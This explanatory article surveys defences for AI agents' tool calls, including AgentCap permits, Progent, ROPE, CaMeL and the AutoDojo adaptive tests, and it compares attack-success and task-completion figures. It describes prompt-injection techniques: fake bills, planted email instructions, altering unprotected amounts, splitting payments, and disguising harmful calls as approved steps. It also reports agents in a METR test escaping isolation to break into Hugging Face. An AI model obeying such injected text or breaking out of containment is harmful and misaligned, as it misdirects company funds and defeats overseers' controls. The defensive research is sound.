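*AgentCap* adds checks on how a call came about. Software around the agent's tools sends each proposed call to a policy engine, which signs a 13-field permit if the call meets the company's policy. A gateway then checks the permit and passes the call to the tool.

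| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who may use it | Agent, session |
| What it covers | Action, resource, stated purpose |
| How long and how often | Time of issue, expiry, number of calls |
| What else must be true | Permissions the agent must already hold, groups of permissions it must not combine |
| Record-keeping | Permit identifier, agent's trust score at issue, link to the audit record |

In the sample banking policy, a permit to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The policy engine issues it only if all seven of these conditions hold:

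- The system hasn't locked the agent out.
- The policy lists the requested tool.
- The protected details of the call, here the recipient, have an acceptable origin.
- The policy allows the stated purpose, which must be paying a bill or sending a payment.
- The agent's trust score is at least 0.8 out of 1.
- The agent already holds a valid permit to check the account balance in the same session.
- The new permit wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

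The purpose check is weak on its own because the model supplies the purpose. An agent tricked by a fake bill will accurately report that its purpose is to pay a bill.

Forbidding certain combinations of permissions addresses harm that isn't visible in any single call. An agent may have good reason to read customer records and good reason to send outside email, but holding both permissions lets it leak the records. *AgentCap* includes a program that checks a policy for such pairs before it is used. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the program classified all 28 pairs and found six that the rules prohibited. It also found that no agent could delete a customer, because the rules for that permission contradicted each other.

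The origin check would catch the fake bill. Whoever writes the policy marks the user's request and certain fields in the company's own systems as trusted, and free text such as emails and documents as untrusted. The software records which values the agent has seen in each place. If the recipient's account number appears only in untrusted text, the engine refuses the permit. If it also appears in the user's request or another trusted field, the payment can proceed.

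This check covers only the details that the policy names. The sample rule protects the recipient but not the amount, so a malicious email could still increase a genuine supplier's payment from $90 to $900. The permit includes neither the recipient nor the amount, so the design relies on the surrounding software to send the same call that the engine approved. It would be safer to put a fingerprint of the full call in the permit and have the gateway check it against the call it receives.

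The single-use limit also applies only to each individual permit. The sample rule does not limit how many permits the agent may request, so a company would still need a ledger to prevent the agent from reusing an old approval with new permits.

### How much the extra checks help

One of AgentCap's controlled tests compares its full set of checks with simpler limits. The agent had a legitimate job, and an attacker tried to add three malicious calls. With unrestricted access, all three went through. With only an expiry and a call budget, the system allowed eight calls before the budget ran out. The full set of checks let the agent complete its job and blocked all three malicious calls.

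The paper doesn't report how many of the eight calls were malicious, so the test can't show how much damage the simpler version allowed. The test does show that the simpler version stopped calls because the budget was empty, regardless of who wanted them. Setting the budget to exactly what the job needed would have reduced the number of calls, but malicious calls could still have used up budget meant for honest ones.

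*AgentCap* also reports results on two public benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and some of the text they read contains planted instructions. The version used had 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks that try to cause direct harm or steal data. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed when there was no attack |
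|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 65.4% | 5.9 points |

Agents complete fewer tasks because the policy blocks some legitimate calls. The agent may have skipped a required step, for example, or the payee may have appeared only in a document that the policy classes as untrusted. A company would have to finish those tasks by hand or loosen the policy.

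Three kinds of attack still worked on GPT-4o. Some only aimed to make the agent write something misleading, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others changed a detail that the policy didn't protect. The rest changed a detail that the policy did protect, but the attacker's value came through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. Better policies could stop the last two kinds.

There are reasons for some caution about the zeros. Each result comes from a single run, and both models are several releases old. The people who wrote the policies followed good practice by fixing them before the tests and including no rules aimed at particular attack texts. But they wrote them by hand from descriptions of the tools and of the benchmark's own user tasks. A company's policy author won't know future requests in advance, so real policies will probably either refuse more honest work or allow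 more attacks. The attacks were also fixed texts that hadn't been adapted to AgentCap.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Issuing a permit typically took 67 millionths of a second and checking one took 80, far less time than a call to a language model takes.

### Progent and permissions that grow during a task

Writing a policy for every kind of task takes work, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to draft rules from the user's request. The rules name the permitted tools and the values each may receive. Ordinary software then refuses any call that doesn't match a rule.

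A request often doesn't contain enough information to write all the rules at the start. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Only after opening the email does the agent find out that it needs to summarise recent messages and post the summary to Slack. Progent's model then proposes new rules, and an SMT solver, a program that can settle logical questions about them, determines whether they allow anything the old rules didn't. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, while those that add permissions need approval from a person or an automatic setting.

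On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when set to approve every added permission. With that setting, only the model's judgment prevents a malicious email from adding a permission, but attack success stayed below 5% with every model that Shi and colleagues tried in that role. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules. Only 6% of the proposed changes added permissions, so the reviewer had few to read.

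*AgentCap* compares its system with Progent on the same 949 attacks. With GPT-4o, agents under Progent completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks and 59.6% of tasks under attack, compared with 78.4% and 74.9% under AgentCap. AgentCap also let fewer attacks through. Progent often refused legitimate calls because the rules its model wrote didn't allow a value that the agent later needed. This seems a real weakness, but the comparison favours AgentCap because its policies were written by hand using the benchmark's task descriptions, while Progent had to write its rules during each task.

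Progent and AgentCap mainly decide which calls are acceptable, so neither replaces the manager's budget.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can score well against fixed attack texts and still fail against someone who keeps rewriting them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers broke twelve published defences this way, most of them in more than 90% of attempts. Those defences tried to make the model resist malicious text or filter it out. Checks on tool calls differ because the attacker has to persuade the model and also get the harmful call past ordinary software.

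AutoDojo tests both kinds of defence. A language model writes an injection, receives only its success rate, and tries again for six rounds. The table shows results for agents running GPT-4o-mini on 57 AgentDojo tasks with 389 attack cases.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard, which filters text | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
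| DRIFT, which checks calls against a plan | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE, which checks where values came from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL, which also tracks where values came from | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but failed against more than a quarter of the adaptive ones, including the fake bill. The adaptive attack sometimes did slightly worse than the fixed one because the researchers didn't let it reuse an existing text. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.

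The banking tasks are the closest to the invoice job. The adaptive attack succeeded in 67.4% of those cases without a defence, in 10.4% with Progent, and in none with ROPE or CaMeL. When nobody attacked it, the agent completed nine of the 16 banking tasks without a defence, eight with ROPE and seven with CaMeL, so in this setting the two defences only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed. CaMeL lost far more of the messaging and travel tasks.

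The differences are smaller with newer models. With GPT-5.4-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 8.7% of cases without a defence and in less than 2% with Progent, ROPE or CaMeL. These figures also come from single runs, and AutoDojo and ROPE share several authors. AutoDojo didn't test AgentCap, so AgentCap's zeros apply only to fixed attacks.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged three runs. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent, in 4.2% with it, and in 2.6% when the attacker disguised the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved. The disguise may have backfired by making the instruction less forceful. The researchers, who work for a security company, tested only one hand-written template for the disguise, and their study hasn't been peer-reviewed. They leave open whether an attack can succeed using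 only actions the agent is already allowed to take, which is the main danger for a permit.

An attacker can also keep trying, because a limit of 40 payments doesn't restrict how many malicious emails the agent reads. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

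The most useful way to test a permit is without the model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) considers attackers who control the model itself, and a tester can imitate them with a short script that requests the worst payments the permit allows. A successful injection could do no more through the same interface than the script does in a test account.

### Honest values from the wrong place

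Origin checks are hard to apply when the user wants the agent to get a detail from outside text. A user might ask the agent to "pay the bill in this file", where the file names the payee. If the check accepts payees from the file, a fake bill can get through, but rejecting them also blocks real bills. Only four of AutoDojo's 16 banking tasks give the agent everything it needs without outside text.

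In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by letting the user's request determine which sources count. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model uses the request to set a rule for each sensitive detail. The rule may require the value to come from the request itself, from a source that the user named and the system can authenticate, or from the user's protected records. If the manager asks the agent to follow Alice's email, a message can supply the payee only if the mail system has verified that it came from Alice. Once the task starts, ordinary software applies the rules, so the wording of a malicious email can't affect the check.

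If an agent can copy an attacker's account number into the protected supplier file, the number will later look trustworthy. ROPE therefore applies the same check to anything the agent writes to protected records.

The check can also go wrong because, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, these systems generally trust whatever the user types. If the manager pastes a supplier's email into her request, they trust any account number in it too.

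The payment service should still match each payment against a whole row of the manager's list, because values can each come from the right source without belonging together.

### Large effects in one call, or many small ones

Counting calls can fail to limit payments, as it does with mass emails, because many payment services accept a file of payments in one request. If the permit counts requests and each file can hold 100 payments, 40 uses allow 4,000 payments, or $3.6 million at $900 each. The enforcement point should open the file, count every payment, and check every payee. ROPE checks every payee by accepting a list only if each item passes.

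Some calls keep having effects after the permit expires. An agent can set up a $500 monthly payment with one call, and the company loses $6,000 over the next year. Similarly, a forwarding rule keeps sending out all incoming email. The simplest approach is to leave such standing instructions out of the permit's scope. If a job needs one, the ledger should charge the full planned amount when the agent creates it, and the instruction should have an end date.

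An agent can also split a large action into several small ones. Suppose the company requires the manager's approval for any payment above $900, and an agent sends an attacker's company $4,500 in five payments of $900. None of the payments requires approval. A total budget limits the loss under one permit, but next week's permit starts with a new budget.

The remedy is to keep a running total for each payee, across all permits and agents, for longer than any permit lasts. Chen's revised risk scheme kept such totals for small coupons that added up to a large refund. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization, which suggests that few systems do this. An honest supplier with five real invoices will also exceed the limit on a total, so exceeding it should prompt a question to the manager rather than an automatic accusation of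 fraud.

### Automatic refills and uncounted routes

An automatic top-up can turn a budget into a rate limit, or remove the limit entirely. Suppose the issuer adds $12,000 whenever the agent has less than $1,000 left. If the agent spends enough to trigger 20 refills over a weekend, it receives another $240,000. Automatic top-ups are convenient for services such as cloud storage, where running out causes an outage, but they defeat the purpose of a payment permit.

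If refills are necessary, their number should be fixed in advance. A budget of $12,000 with at most two equal refills allows a total of up to $36,000, which the manager can consider before she agrees. The ledger should also record refills under the original job, so that the agent can't restart the allowance by opening a new session.

A count also fails if the agent can perform the same action without going through the counter. The finance agent might have a web browser with a saved login for the bank's site, or be able to run a program that contains the company's API key. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the version of Progent that sits between an existing agent and its outside tools can't control built-in tools that don't use that connection. Installing Progent inside the agent's own software closes this gap but requires a few changes to the code.

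A permit can limit only actions that have to pass through its enforcement point. For payments, the company should therefore give the bank credential only to the gateway, remove saved logins from the agent's computer and restrict which sites it can reach. Because isolation can fail, the company should also compare the bank statement with the ledger every day. A payment that appears only on the statement means that someone has bypassed the gateway. In July 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

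### A payment tool labelled read-only

Many systems let an agent read freely and require approval only for actions that change something. They use each tool's description to tell the two apart. If a payment tool is described as read-only, a call to it may skip the approval step and go uncounted in the ledger.

Xu and colleagues tested this error with CapLease and its authority check on 9,584 security cases.

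| Error in the trusted information | Unsafe actions allowed |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A tool that changes something was labelled read-only | 9,302 (97.1%) |
| Outside content was treated as coming from the user | 9,020 (94.1%) |
| The company's policy was left out | 141 (1.5%) |

These figures show how little protection remains when a description is wrong. They don't measure how often real descriptions are wrong, because the researchers introduced each error on purpose. CapLease's durable records didn't help, because they count uses of an authorization and depend on someone having classified it correctly.

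Guessing a tool's risk from its name or written description is a poor alternative to using signed descriptions. In a separate test, researchers hid the risky actions of 27 high-risk tools inside a general-purpose tool, and both guessing methods accepted all 27. Unsigned labels also failed, because an attacker could change them to describe a risky tool as safe. Signed descriptions stopped both tricks for all 27 tools and still allowed 47 harmless tools to work inside the same kind of general-purpose tool.

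A signature on a tool's description proves only that nobody has changed the description since its author signed it. Someone still has to check that the description is true, for example by running the tool in a test account and looking for changes in the records. They should repeat the check whenever the supplier updates the tool, and assume that any unknown tool can change records.

### Using up the budget on purpose

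An attacker who can't steal money may still be able to block legitimate work. If strangers can email the agent requests for small refunds that the policy allows, they can use up the day's refunds before real customers ask. A counted permit makes this easier than a time limit does, because each use they waste is unavailable to anyone else.

The best protection is to assign uses to particular work. If each of the 40 payments is tied to a listed invoice, a junk request can't use up any of them. When the work isn't known in advance, as with refunds, the company can give each customer a small limit within the shared total. It can also reserve part of the budget for requests that an employee has confirmed.

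If refused requests don't count against an agent, a compromised agent can keep testing the policy until it finds a gap. But if they do count, an attacker can cause refusals on purpose to get the agent locked out.

*AgentCap* takes the stricter approach. By default, an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refusal or other anomaly cuts the score by 30%. After three anomalies in a row, the system revokes all the agent's permissions. Each normal result restores only 1% of the gap between the score and 1.

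The sample payment rule makes this harsher still because it requires a score of at least 0.8. A single refusal would lower even a perfect score to 0.7 and block further payments until the agent had produced 41 normal results. An agent that began at 0.8 would need 79 normal results. A malicious email that caused one refused payment could hold up the remaining invoices for the rest of the day. In AgentCap's tests of 23 settings, it took between one and ten anomalies to trigger a lockout, but allowing more anomalies also gives a compromised agent more attempts.

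In the invoice example, if a payment to an unknown account is refused, the system should pause that invoice and alert the manager, while payments that exactly match her list continue. A limit on failed requests per hour would slow an agent that keeps probing. Locking the agent out makes more sense when the refusals suggest that it is trying to change its own permissions.

### When permits run out too often

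A limit so tight that it needs frequent renewal brings back the approval fatigue that comes with a prompt for every payment. If the manager approved only five payments at a time, she would see eight requests for the same 40 invoices, and an attacker could trigger more requests by wasting uses.

Several systems ask a person to confirm an action when outside text has influenced it. Narisetty and colleagues warn that this adds to approval fatigue and lets attackers target the person's judgment. Progent's perfect result with manual review came from an experiment in which the reviewer read every added permission and removed unsuitable rules, but a manager with other work may be less careful.

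A permit that covers the whole job avoids most of these requests. If the agent needs more, the request should show how it used its previous allowance and what has changed since the last approval, such as "one new supplier, $870, account number taken from an email". A manager who sees only a button labelled "add 40 more payments" can't tell an unusually busy month from an attack.
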